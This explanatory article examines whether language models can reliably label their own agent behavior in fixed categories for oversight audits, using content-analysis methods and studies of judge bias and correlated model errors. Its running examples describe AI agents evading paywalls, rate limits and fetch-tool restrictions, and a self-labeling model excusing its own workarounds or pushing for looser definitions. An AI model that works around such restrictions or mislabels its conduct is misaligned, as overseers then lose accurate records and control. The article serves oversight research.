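# How Reliable Language Models Are When They Label Their Own Behavior in Fixed Categories

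## What it means for a model to label its own behavior

A language model labels its own behavior when it assigns something it has written or done to one category from a fixed list. That category is called a self-label, even if another copy of the same model assigns it. Developers use self-labels to decide which actions need a person's approval, to search old records for incidents and to compile statistics on what their systems do. This kind of labeling comes from content analysis, a family of social-science methods in which people sort the contents of newspapers, speeches or interviews into categories they can count. Content analysts have long had rules for deciding when to trust such counts, but most of those rules assume that whoever sorts the material did not produce it, which is not true when a model labels its own work.

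In a hypothetical case that is hard to label, a company sends an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools such as a web browser) to collect a year of shipping prices from a trade website. The site requires a paid access token for the full table, and the agent has none. It tries an older address on the same site, gets the table without a token, downloads it and reports the job done. A model then has to label the episode as "met no restriction", "stopped or asked for permission", "used a permitted alternative", "worked around the restriction" or "other". The right label depends on whether the site's owner left the old address open on purpose, which would make it a permitted alternative, or forgot to close it, which would mean the agent got past a paywall. The model that labels the episode may also be the one that earlier treated the old address as acceptable to use.

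*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sorts Claude's unintended actions into four categories. One is working around a restriction to reach data that requires a token or a fee.

The question in the invented case concerns a single episode. An auditor can check the logs to answer "Did the agent work around a restriction in this session?" But "Do you tend to work around restrictions?" is about the model's general tendencies, including in situations it has never met, so no single log could settle it. A model might do well on one question and badly on the other. For example, it could label every session correctly and still describe itself as an agent that never works around restrictions. An overseer can estimate the tendency by counting the labels on particular episodes, provided that the labels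 are right and the episodes are typical.

### Why overseers want closed categories

A category scheme is a closed list of categories into which every item must go. The unit is the item that receives one label, whether a message, a single use of a tool or a whole session. An overseer could instead ask the model for a paragraph on each unit, which would usually hold more information than a label, but a million paragraphs would be hard to use.

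Labels can be counted, which lets researchers summarize large amounts of behavior. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers had Claude score 998,481 tool calls (single actions that an agent takes through a piece of software) for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Based on Claude's classifications, 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. There are often too many records for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. A first automated scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. One person working full time would need more than 75 years to read the flagged transcripts at a minute each.

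Fixed categories also let an overseer compare one period with another. Anthropic (2026) makes such a comparison in the January edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude. Researchers ask Claude set questions about anonymized transcripts and sort the conversations into five types of interaction. One type, "directive", covers conversations in which the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. Its share on the Claude.ai service rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic concludes that the August figure overstated how fast people were moving toward full delegation. That conclusion depends on the classifier having applied "directive" the same way all year, since a slightly looser interpretation of "minimal" would change the share even if people used Claude in the same way. New categories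 also have no earlier results to compare with. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) introduced a classifier that sorts conversations by their main output into more than 30 categories, the largest being explanations at 17%, so comparisons over time using those categories can only start from that edition.

Fixed labels also let software act on a model's judgment. A program can stop when a risk field reads HIGH, but it can't do much with a paragraph about risk. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding agent in which a classifier checks each tool call and blocks the ones it judges too dangerous. If the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

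Sorting behavior into fixed categories loses detail. "Worked around the restriction" covers both an agent that tried an old web address and an agent that stole a colleague's password, and the total doesn't distinguish them. A closed list also has no specific category for behavior that its writers didn't foresee. For example, one of the four headings that Anthropic used for Claude's unintended actions is the use of URL-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's web-fetching tool. It is hard to imagine anyone listing that in advance. A coder (any person or model that assigns categories by following written instructions) using the five headings above would probably label it either "worked around the restriction" or "other". Both are defensible, so the count for each category would depend on the coder's choice.

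The usual remedy for behavior that fits no category is to keep an "other" category and read what lands in it. Anthropic gave Claude opt-out answers such as "other" and "not inferable" in its study of tool calls, but privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. An "other" category that nobody can read still keeps bad guesses out of the remaining categories, but it doesn't reveal what the scheme missed. A different approach is to derive the categories from the data. The same study reports why Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stops work on its own, using clusters of reasons that Claude identified in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. In 12% of these stops the agent was asking for missing credentials, tokens or access, which is what an overseer would have wanted from the agent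 on the shipping site. But a table of stops leaves out every session in which the agent was blocked and carried on anyway, and trends are hard to track when the clusters are generated afresh each time.

### Four arrangements, by distance from the producer

"The model labels its own behavior" can describe quite different set-ups. Four of them matter, ordered here by how far the labeler stands from the model that produced the behavior:

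- Same-reply labeling: the model writes the label in the same reply as the action.
- Same-conversation labeling: the model acts, and a later message in the same conversation asks it for a label.
- Fresh-copy labeling: another copy of the same model, in a new conversation, reads a transcript and labels it.
- Outside labeling: a different model or a person assigns the label.

Only the last of these produces something other than a self-label.

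OpenHands, a platform for building coding agents, uses same-reply labeling. Whenever the model calls a tool that can change something, it must fill in a field named security_risk. In the same call, it writes the command and one of four values: LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or UNKNOWN. The program then uses the value to decide whether to pause for the user, without calling a model again. Under the default policy, it pauses for HIGH and UNKNOWN but not for MEDIUM, although the OpenHands documentation describes MEDIUM as "review recommended". So if the model rates a dangerous command MEDIUM instead of HIGH, the command runs without a person seeing it first. According to the documentation, someone can also manipulate the model or use encoding tricks to hide a dangerous command from it. OpenHands offers pattern-matching checks that don't use a model, and when the checks and the model disagree, the higher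 concrete risk level applies.

In same-conversation labeling, a model labels its behavior in the conversation where that behavior occurred, as when a programmer asks a coding agent to review a change it has just finished. The model processes the conversation as one long text divided into user and assistant turns. By the time the programmer asks for the review, the assistant's turns already contain the code and anything the assistant wrote to justify it.

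A fresh copy of the model receives the same code or transcript in the user's turn, as material to examine, and has no record of having produced it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an optional feature of Codex, the company's coding agent, that works roughly this way. When the main agent wants to act outside its sandbox (the restricted area in which it may act freely), a second Codex agent approves or denies the request. The second agent sees a compact transcript with the user's messages, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the proposed action, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. The Economic Index also belongs here, with two qualifications. Claude is partly labeling the user's conduct in those conversations, and the version of Claude that classifies a conversation may not be the version that took part in it. A different version is still closer to a fresh copy than to an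 outsider, because the two versions probably share many habits of judgment.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate their own code and actions in the same reply, in a later turn and in a new conversation. For one comparison, they had Claude Sonnet 4 rate code that GPT-5 had written. Models tended to judge the same action more favorably when the layout of the conversation presented it as their own.

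That result favors labelers further from the model that produced the behavior, but each step away can lose evidence. Suppose the agent on the shipping site had written in its reasoning, before it downloaded the table, that the old address looked like something the owner had forgotten to close. That sentence would be nearly enough to decide the label, and the agent may still have access to it. A reviewer like the one in Codex, which works without the hidden reasoning, would have to infer the point from the web requests, and a person reading a summary might never learn that there were two addresses. A model that labels its own behavior can also lack evidence. If it fills in a risk level while proposing a command, the command hasn't run yet, so its effects can't inform the label.

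### Reliability and validity

Labels can be unreliable or invalid, and the two problems are easily confused. Labels are reliable if labeling the same material again, or having someone else label it, gives the same result, and valid if they capture what they are said to measure. Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote one of the standard textbooks of content analysis, divides reliability into stability, reproducibility and accuracy, each more demanding than the one before.

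Stability is whether the same coder gives the same unit the same label a second time. Reproducibility is whether different coders, working separately from the same codebook, choose the same labels. A codebook contains the written definitions, decision rules and examples for a category scheme. Accuracy is whether the labels match a trusted standard, such as labels from experts who examined each unit carefully and settled their disagreements. Two coders will agree on some units by chance, so analysts usually report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which measure agreement beyond the level expected by chance.

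Stability is the easiest of the three to test and the least informative, especially with a language model. Suppose an audit covers twenty sessions in which the shipping agent got past a restriction it should have respected. On Monday the auditors ask the model to label the sessions, and it labels all twenty "used a permitted alternative". On Friday they ask again and get the same answers. The labels are perfectly stable, but all of them are wrong. A person who had made this mistake might have wavered on a few sessions by Friday, which would have given the auditors a hint, but a model set to pick its most probable answer each time may give them none.

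Asking five copies of the model instead of one doesn't help much either. The copies have the same training, so they very likely apply the same standard for what counts as permitted. Their agreement is more like one coder repeating an answer than five coders reaching it independently. The auditors need coders who could plausibly have made different mistakes to test reproducibility, and they need to find out what the website's owner allowed in each session to test accuracy.

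Even accurate labels can lack validity, meaning that they don't measure what the overseer wants to know. Suppose the codebook defines "worked around the restriction" as any session in which the site first refuses the agent and the agent later obtains the same data. Experts can apply that rule almost without error, and a model can match them on every session. But the category also includes sessions in which the user supplied a valid token halfway through, so an overseer who reads the total as a count of misconduct will be misled even if every label is correct. Anthropic encountered this problem with one of the riskiest clusters in its sample, a set of tool calls that built disguised backdoors for stealing access keys and had an average risk score of 6.0. Careful coders might all agree on a high score for such calls, based on the text. Yet Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts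 in the sample were staged tests, in which case the score describes how dangerous the action would have been if it were real. Agreement among coders can't establish whether that is the right thing to measure, because the answer depends on what the overseer wants to know.

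## Writing categories that people and models can apply the same way

Coders can only agree on a category if they read its definition the same way. A name like "worked around the restriction" doesn't settle whether a failed attempt counts, or whether it matters that the agent admitted everything afterward. Two colleagues might answer these questions the same way out of shared habit, but an outsider or a language model that sees only the name could easily answer differently. A codebook puts the answers in writing. Berg, in *Content Analysis*, wants such rules to be in place before the analysis begins and to cover every variation in the material.

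### Choosing the unit and the number of labels

In *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews*, Campbell, Quincy and colleagues (2013) first standardize the stretches of text that coders label, then try to improve the categories. That order makes sense because coders who divide the material differently aren't labeling the same things. Suppose the shipping agent meets three restrictions in one session. It asks the user about one, stops at another and gets around the third. A coder who labels whole sessions will record one label, a coder who labels each restriction will record three, and rewording the categories won't make them agree.

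In the invented audit of the shipping agent, the unit is an episode. An episode starts when the log shows an explicit refusal, such as an access error, a paywall notice or a denied permission. It ends with the agent's last step toward the denied result. A program can find the start of every episode without judgment, but the audit misses violations that don't trigger a refusal. Since a session without a refusal contains no episode, the audit can drop the category "met no restriction" and use separate categories for stopping and asking permission instead.

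A single episode can still contain several kinds of conduct. The agent might ask for permission, get no answer for two minutes and then work around the restriction. Auditors could let coders apply several labels, which keeps more detail, or only one, which makes the counts add up to the number of episodes. The invented audit allows one label, and "worked around the restriction" overrides the others if it applies at any point. The totals therefore don't show how often the agent asked first and then didn't wait.

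### Completing the list and removing overlaps

*The content analysis guidebook* (Neuendorf, 2002) lists three requirements for categories. They should be exhaustive, so that every unit fits in a category, and mutually exclusive, so that none fits in more than one. They should also be at an appropriate level of measurement. In the shipping audit, the numbers 1 to 5 are only names, so an average label of 2.6 would mean nothing.

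It is easy to write overlapping categories without noticing. Carmona‑Díaz, Jiménez‑Leal and colleagues (2026), in *An AI‑powered research assistant in the lab*, asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to create categories for 3,183 personal goals from participants in Colombia and sort the goals into them. It proposed eleven categories, including "Language Learning" and "Education and Learning", and gave learning English as an example of both. Three evaluators checked whether the categories were relevant, mutually exclusive, similarly abstract and no more numerous than the research needed. All three failed the draft on exclusivity and abstraction, and the researchers merged two pairs of categories, leaving nine. In the shipping audit, a category like "used a colleague's password" would also fail the abstraction test, because it is one way of working around a restriction and belongs inside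 that broader category.

The invented scheme now has these five categories:

1. Stopped and reported: the agent took no further step toward the denied result and told the user about the refusal.
2. Asked permission: the agent asked someone with the right to lift the restriction, and went no further unless that person agreed.
3. Used a permitted alternative: the agent took a different route that written permission already covered, without having to ask.
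4. Worked around the restriction: the agent took a different route that no permission covered.
5. Other or cannot tell.

Category 5 covers behavior that fits no other category ("other") and logs that don't show enough to decide ("can't tell"). If an agent repeats a refused request forty times and then gives up without telling anyone, the coder marks it "other" because the log is clear but no other category describes the behavior. If the log ends just after the refusal, the coder can't tell what the agent did next. Adding a category could fix the first problem but not the second. The audit counts both together, but coders note which one they mean. A model could also put awkward cases in category 5, so auditors should read everything there and revise the scheme if "other" keeps growing.

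### Conduct that coders can see and intent they have to infer

Content analysts call content manifest if it is visible on the surface, like a word in a headline, and latent if a coder has to interpret the material to find it. In 1999, Potter and Levine‐Donnerstein divided latent content into pattern content, which lies in a combination of cues in the material, and projective content, which depends more on coders' own judgment, for example about whether a remark is cruel. They argued that researchers should think about reliability and validity differently for different kinds of content.

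The category "Used a credential that nobody gave it" is close to manifest content, because a coder or a short program can compare the token in the agent's request with the list of tokens issued for the task. "Worked around the restriction" is pattern content, because the coder has to connect a refusal, a later step toward the same result, and the absence of permission in between.

"Deceptive" is projective and much harder to apply. Suppose the agent tells the user that it took the price table "from the public site". That statement is deceptive if the agent had recognized that the table was closed to it and careless if it hadn't, but the log contains the same words in both cases. With a human worker, coders could draw on their experience of why people say such things, but it's unclear how much of that experience applies to a language model. The model's own explanation doesn't settle the matter.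 In *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis*, Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues (2023) had a model give a reason for each label. They warn that researchers don't know how far such reasons reflect the way the model decides, and they treat the reasons as an aid for human reviewers.

A codebook can replace "deceptive" with something coders can check, such as "the final report names a source other than the one in the log". I expect coders to apply that category far more consistently than "deceptive", but it will include honest mistakes, so an overseer who wants to know about deception would still have to argue that the counted cases were intentional.

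Dunivin (2025), in *Scaling hermeneutics*, found a similar gap between visible and inferred content. Two people and GPT-4 applied nine yes-or-no categories to newspaper passages about the scholar and activist W.E.B. Du Bois. On the category for prizes, buildings and other lasting things named after Du Bois, the two people agreed with a kappa of 0.94, and GPT-4 matched their agreed labels perfectly. Another category, for activist organizations engaging with Du Bois's legacy, often takes some inference about who is speaking. The people reached a kappa of 0.64 on it, their lowest, and GPT-4 reached 0.30, though the 0.30 is rough because only 11 of the 111 passages belonged to that category.

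### A full entry for one category

Each category needs a definition, rules for when to apply it and when not to, a typical case, and a borderline case with its answer. In the invented audit, the entry for category 4, "worked around the restriction", reads as follows:

- **Definition:** After a refusal, the agent took at least one step toward the denied result by a different route that no written permission available to it at the time covered.
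- **Apply if** the agent used a credential that nobody gave it for this task; fetched the denied data from another address, a stored copy or another tool; switched off or altered the check that refused it; or split or disguised a request to get it past the check.
- **Apply even if** the step failed, the agent reported it afterward, the agent asked for permission but acted before the answer came, or the user approved something that only someone else had the right to approve.
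- **Do not apply if** the refusal message, the task instructions or the owner's documentation opens the route to the agent (category 3); if a person with the right to lift the restriction approved the step beforehand (category 2); if the agent discussed the route but never tried it (label what it did instead); or if the log lacks the request that would decide the matter (category 5).
- **Typical case:** The site asks for a paid token. The agent finds a colleague's token in a shared folder and downloads the table with it.
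- **Borderline case:** The agent tries an older address on the same site and the table loads without a token. Nothing the agent has seen mentions that address. Label it 4, because a page that loads is not a permission.

The borderline case gives coders a rule for the original shipping episode. They check whether the agent had written permission and no longer have to guess what the site's owner intended. The episode stays in category 4 even if the owner later explains that the old address was open on purpose. The category 4 total therefore counts unapproved routes, including some harmless ones, and anyone who publishes it should describe it that way.

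Even a carefully worded category can fail if a neighboring one is worded loosely. Suppose category 3 read "the agent found another available way to complete the task". In another invented episode, an agent is copying customs records from a partner company's database, which limits it to 500 records a day. The agent notices that a function for producing monthly summaries has no limit, and uses it to copy the remaining 40,000 records. The function was available and the agent completed the task, so it could correctly file the episode under the loosely worded category 3. Under the stricter wording, a coder has to find text that permits bulk copying through the summary function. There is none, so the label is 4. Under the loose wording, the coder has to judge whether the route seemed acceptable, and an agent that labels its own work already made that judgment when it took the route.

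### Rewording a codebook for a model

Codebooks written for people often fail with a model because they leave things out. Chew and colleagues point out that researchers clarify definitions in conversation and don't always write down what they decided. Coders who took part can remember those decisions, but a model has only the text, and a human coder from outside the team is in much the same position. Halpin (2024), in *Inter coder agreement in qualitative coding*, distinguishes agreement within the team that developed a codebook from agreement that extends to coders who had no part in it. An audit needs agreement with outsiders, so a codebook that depends on the team's memory is incomplete whether a person or a model applies it.

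Some of the wording changes a model needs are hard to predict. Dunivin had a category called "Academic Repute" for stories in which academics brought up Du Bois. People understood it, but GPT-4 kept reading it as Du Bois's own standing as an academic. Several rewrites failed before a new title, "Out of the Mouth of Academics", helped. The preprint, *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs* (Dunivin, 2024), describes a dramatic improvement from the new title. The journal version reports that wording changes like this one greatly reduced systematic errors but didn't raise kappa dramatically.

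Systematic errors can badly distort label counts. With the original definition, GPT-4 put 10 of the 111 passages in the category for Du Bois's activism, compared with 23 in the human standard. With the revised definition, it put 24 there, and kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.81. One edit, an instruction to include activism that was "either explicitly noted or clearly implied through context", alone raised kappa from 0.73 to 0.81.

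The title of category 4 could cause this kind of trouble. Programmers call almost any temporary fix a workaround, usually without disapproval, so a model trained on their writing might put ordinary bug fixes in the category or treat the category as harmless. Auditors could try a second title, such as "got past a refusal without permission", and see whether the labels change.

Dunivin also found that GPT-4 was more likely to follow a clause near the start of a definition, and that instructions to do something worked better than instructions not to. Auditors can therefore reword many exclusions as positive instructions, such as "if the agent only discussed the route, label what it did instead". Dunivin left out examples because GPT-4 carried details from them into its decisions about other passages, but expected most coding tasks to benefit from them. The typical and borderline cases should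 stay in the codebook for human coders, and auditors can test whether including them in the model's prompt helps.

### Separate prompts and stated reasons

Changing the prompt's layout made about as much difference as many changes of wording. GPT-4's mean kappa against the human standard was 0.68 when it received one category per prompt and had to give a short rationale before its label. It was 0.60 with the whole codebook in one prompt and a rationale, 0.59 with separate prompts and no rationale, and 0.46 with the whole codebook in one prompt and no rationale. The two people had a mean kappa of 0.78 with each other.

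These averages come from nine categories, 111 passages and a model that is now several generations old. The effect also varied by category. When the prompt held the whole codebook, kappa fell from 1.00 to 0.75 for things named after Du Bois, but the layout made almost no difference for passages that list Du Bois among similar figures. The 2025 article reuses the GPT-4 results from the 2024 preprint, so it can't show whether the effect holds in newer models. Many current models already reason at length before they answer, so asking for a rationale may now add less. Running each layout on a pilot sample would be an easy way to check a newer model.

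The comparison of prompts also doesn't carry over directly to a scheme in which each unit gets one label. Dunivin's categories could overlap, so a passage could receive several. Chew and colleagues used a single prompt for sets of mutually exclusive categories, and went through the categories one by one only where several could apply. Five separate prompts about a shipping episode might produce two yeses, or none, which would complicate the final count but be useful in a pilot. If the model often answers yes to both categories 3 and 4, either the definitions overlap or the model applies "permitted" differently from the people who wrote them.

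### Having a model review the labels

A codebook can do well in testing and still produce poor labels on the full material. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (Dunivin, Noori and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o applied six yes-or-no categories to 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation discussed how open-source software projects were doing. The test measured F1, which combines precision (the share of labeled cases that are true) with recall (the share of true cases that the coder labeled). A perfect score is 1, and the categories scored from 0.74 to 1.00. One of the researchers then checked 60 positive labels per category from the full set and found that 8% were wrong in the best category and more than half were wrong in the worst.

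Some of the errors came from emails that debated a criterion without applying it, for example by arguing over whether a rule existed. Such emails were rare in the development set, and the researchers had treated them as edge cases. Agent logs probably contain many similar passages. An agent may write "I could use the admin token, but I shouldn't", and a careless coder would notice the mention of an admin token and choose category 4. The entry therefore excludes routes that the agent only discussed.

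To remove the wrong labels, the researchers added a second call to the same model. This call received the email, the definition, the first call's rationale and a description of common errors, then confirmed or rejected the label. It was supposed to keep any label supported by at least one sound reason. The researchers had to repeat that rule in the prompt because the model tended to reject labels that had one bad reason and one good one. They used this review on four categories, and F1 rose by between 0.04 and 0.25. The category for mentors' involvement improved most, from 0.55 to 0.79. That gain may be somewhat overstated, since the estimates draw partly on the same checked emails that the researchers had used to identify the model's errors.

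This review only examined positive labels, which suits a category that the first pass applies too often. In an audit of misconduct, reviewing only the episodes labeled "worked around the restriction" could do harm, because it can lower that count but never raise it, and the cases missed by a lenient first pass will be in the other categories. For such audits, Dunivin and colleagues suggest checking a sample of the negatives and, if many are wrong, having the reviewer change a negative to a positive wherever it finds a valid reason. In the shipping audit, the reviewer should start with category 3. A second call to the same model may interpret what is permitted the same way as the first, so its approval isn't independent evidence that a label is right.

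### Piloting, revising and freezing the text

In a pilot, people and the model label a few units separately, compare their answers and revise any wording in the category definitions that let them disagree. Jiang, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and Machine Perspectives*, did this with interviews about participation in the arts. Two researchers and an OpenAI model marked whether each of ten segments discussed meaningful relationships built on a shared interest in the arts. The model flagged a friendship with a school janitor over poetry, which both researchers had missed, and after discussion they widened the definition to include it. In the next round the model did not count two mentors who had bonded over teaching art, and the researchers added arts mentoring to the definition. After three revisions the researchers and the model agreed on all ten segments.

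The researchers then tested the same wording on 100 new segments. F1 averaged about 0.82, and roughly a quarter of the segments the model marked positive had negative human labels, even though a segment counted as positive if either researcher had marked it positive. Perfect agreement on the ten pilot segments was a poor predictor of how well the wording would work on others.

In Jiang and colleagues' pilot, the model helped move the boundary, which was reasonable because the question of who befriended the janitor didn't concern its own conduct. When a model labels its own conduct, the same procedure would let it argue for a wider definition of "permitted alternative", perhaps with the same reasoning that led it to take the route. Auditors can use its explanations to find unclear wording, but the people responsible for the restrictions should decide where the boundary goes.

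Once the pilot is over, the auditors should freeze the text and test it on units they didn't use for the revisions. Neuendorf likewise treats pilot reliability and final reliability separately. Suppose the auditors start with 60 test episodes, find that the model disagrees with the human coders on eight, and add a clause for each. The model may then agree with the coders on all 60, but only because the auditors wrote the new version to fit those episodes. Trying ten wordings and keeping the one that scores best on the test sample causes the same problem, even if no clause refers to a particular episode.

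The 2025 article on the Du Bois study describes revising the definitions against the same 111 passages used to calculate kappa, although the 2024 preprint mentions a separate training set. If the later description is right, GPT-4's kappa of 0.68 is probably higher than it would have been on new passages. The comparisons between layouts are less likely to be affected, because every layout used the same definitions. Dunivin's own advice is to split the human-labeled passages in two and set one part aside until the definitions are final.

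When a model applies the codebook, the prompt layout, the instructions for any second review, and the model's version and settings can all change the labels. The auditors should therefore freeze these along with the definitions and record them all under one version number. If the test then shows poor agreement, they can revise the codebook again, but they will need new episodes for the next test.

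## Choosing independent coders and drawing the test sample

After freezing the codebook, the auditors need coders and new episodes for them to label. A bad choice of either can make poor self-labels look good. Coders who have read the agent's explanation may start to agree with it, and a sample made up mostly of episodes the agent flagged will contain few that it missed.

### What independence requires

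Only coders who work independently can test reproducibility. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, asks that they not talk to each other about the task, and that they all have the same written instructions and no others. Auditors can easily raise agreement by picking coders who know each other well or have a stake in the result, training them without documenting it, or letting them discuss the instructions and settle doubtful cases by consensus. But a new group with only the codebook might not reproduce those coders' labels.

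In the shipping audit, coders shouldn't see the self-label. A coder who reads "used a permitted alternative" beside a log will look for the permission first, and may mistake something else for it. Seeing the agent's justification is worse, because it gives coders reasons to choose a particular label. Coders can also guess the self-label from how the episodes are delivered, for example if the flagged ones come in a separate folder, so auditors should shuffle flagged and unflagged episodes together and not tell coders the proportions.

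Coders also shouldn't know which model produced the behavior. An employee of the developer might go easier on the company's newest model, or harder on it to avoid looking biased.

People who wrote the codebook make poor test coders because they know what they meant, including what they forgot to write down. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), three PhD students, 165 crowd workers and 13 language models applied the same codebooks to texts from 14 political science studies. The students didn't discuss difficult cases, since that could have given them shared interpretations that the models lacked. But the students were the researchers themselves and had also prepared the codebooks. In a small audit team, the coders may also be the people who wrote the codebook. The team should then recruit at least one coder who had no part in writing it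 and check whether that person disagrees with the others more than they disagree with each other.

Auditors can train independent coders as long as they write down everything they teach and give the same material to every coder, including the models. Nakamura and colleagues did not train their coders, and they think a trained team would probably have agreed more.

### Deciding what each coder sees

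An outside coder may disagree with an agent's self-label simply because the coder saw less than the agent did. If the agent correctly labels a workaround but the coder sees only the agent's last message, "The price table is attached", the coder has to answer "can't tell". The labels then differ even though neither the agent nor the coder made a mistake.

Auditors should decide in advance what goes into each coder's packet. For the workaround category, coders need the task instructions, the refusal, all later requests and responses, any documentation the agent opened, any approvals from people, and the final report. The packet leaves out the agent's self-label and reasoning.

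Coders can usually label episodes without the agent's reasoning, because the codebook's questions are only about written permission. If a category depends on what the agent believed, coders can label each episode from the packet first and again after reading the reasoning. The auditors keep both labels and count how many episodes changed label.

Giving the same packet to a fresh copy of the model also helps. If the copy and the human coders disagree, a difference in evidence can't be the reason. If the copy disagrees with the original self-label, the cause could be the missing evidence or the missing conversation, and separating those takes a more elaborate comparison. Auditors should record exactly what each coder received, including any logs they shortened to fit a model's input limit.

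### Experts, crowd workers and models

Trained experts are the natural choice when a label depends on technical knowledge, such as whether an access token's terms cover bulk downloads. In *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025) used experts to set the reference labels for 210 Spanish news articles on municipal finance. The experts deliberated over questions such as whether each article criticized a local government and who made the criticism. The researchers then gave the same tasks to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic and to students, whom they paid based on performance. The models came closer to the expert labels than the students did on every task, even when the researchers counted only the more competent half of the students.

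Labels that experts agree on through discussion can serve as a standard of accuracy, but they can't show that the codebook is reproducible, because the experts didn't code independently. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, add that coders should be "common enough to be found elsewhere". If only two engineers at one company can apply the codebook, nobody outside the company can check their work.

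Crowd workers are easy to find elsewhere, and most have no stake in how the agent performs. They also cost less than experts, so an audit can afford more of them. In the political science comparison, though, they agreed with the PhD students consistently less than recent models did. Server logs would probably be harder for them than political texts, and a company may not be able to show customers' logs to strangers. A crowd worker might also paste the episode into a chatbot, and a model would then do the coding without anyone knowing. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and screened for bots to reduce that risk.

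A fresh copy of the same model very likely shares the agent's standards, but it can read all 10,000 episodes at little cost. If its labels differ from the original ones, the cause can't be different training. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) treats repeated runs, different prompts and different models as separate checks on reliability. Five runs of one model with one prompt provide only the first of these checks.

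A model from the same family, such as an older or smaller version, differs somewhat from the agent and may already be available under the same contract and privacy terms. A model from another developer is a better candidate because it was trained differently and there is less obvious reason to expect it to favor the agent. However, models from different developers still have a lot in common.

### Shared mistakes and shared preferences

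When two language models both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, they choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using results from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

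Shared mistakes matter for labeling because a judge can't catch an error it would make itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judge models mark the answers of 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. They measured each judge's similarity to each model by comparing the two models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions, adjusting for how often models of that accuracy would agree by chance. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. The link weakened but remained when the researchers controlled for the marked model's accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

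In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes grew more alike as models became more capable. They note that their results are correlations, and that to establish cause they would need a way to make a model less similar without making it worse.

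A judge can also be related to a model through that model's training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had three large "teacher" models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, each write answers to 30,000 prompts, then trained small "student" models on each set of answers. The teachers then judged pairs of students against each other. The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. If its teacher gives it a 60% win rate and the other judge gives it 40%, the teacher's figure is 20% above the 50% average. The score averages this excess over the two students in a pair.

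For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but a different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

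These scores come from one small student model, and the effect almost vanished when the researchers compared students of GPT-4o with students of Llama. But a coder from another developer may still be related to the agent if one was trained on the other's outputs, and developers often don't disclose such training.

Hiding the agent's name wouldn't solve this. The judges in the leakage experiments recognized their students' answers no better than chance, yet a simple text classifier correctly identified which of the three teachers had trained a student 82% of the time. Having another model rewrite the answers to remove differences in style lowered the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. More simply, an audit of agent logs can leave out the agent's running commentary, which also removes much of its style.

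*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) gives a further reason to leave out the agent's commentary. Żatuchin reanalyzed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. There was no clear sign that a model preferred its own writing to that of other models (the estimated preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a range from −0.8 to 4.6). But all five models favored model-written text over human-written text. For products, they chose GPT-4's description over the human one 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time. A coder model from another developer may therefore find the agent's polished explanation as persuasive as a copy of the agent would.

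None of these experiments had models label an agent's conduct, so their numbers don't apply directly here. The results still make it risky to assume that models from different developers make different mistakes.

### What agreement between three models is worth

A formula from survey statistics shows how much correlated errors reduce the value of extra judges:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

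Averaging n independent judges divides the variance of their errors by n. If their errors have a positive average correlation ρ (rho), the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the average is only as steady as one from fewer independent judges. Three judges are equivalent to three independent judges when ρ is 0 and to only one when ρ is 1.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three recent models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of answers where the better answer was known. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The three models were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, or 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56). They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

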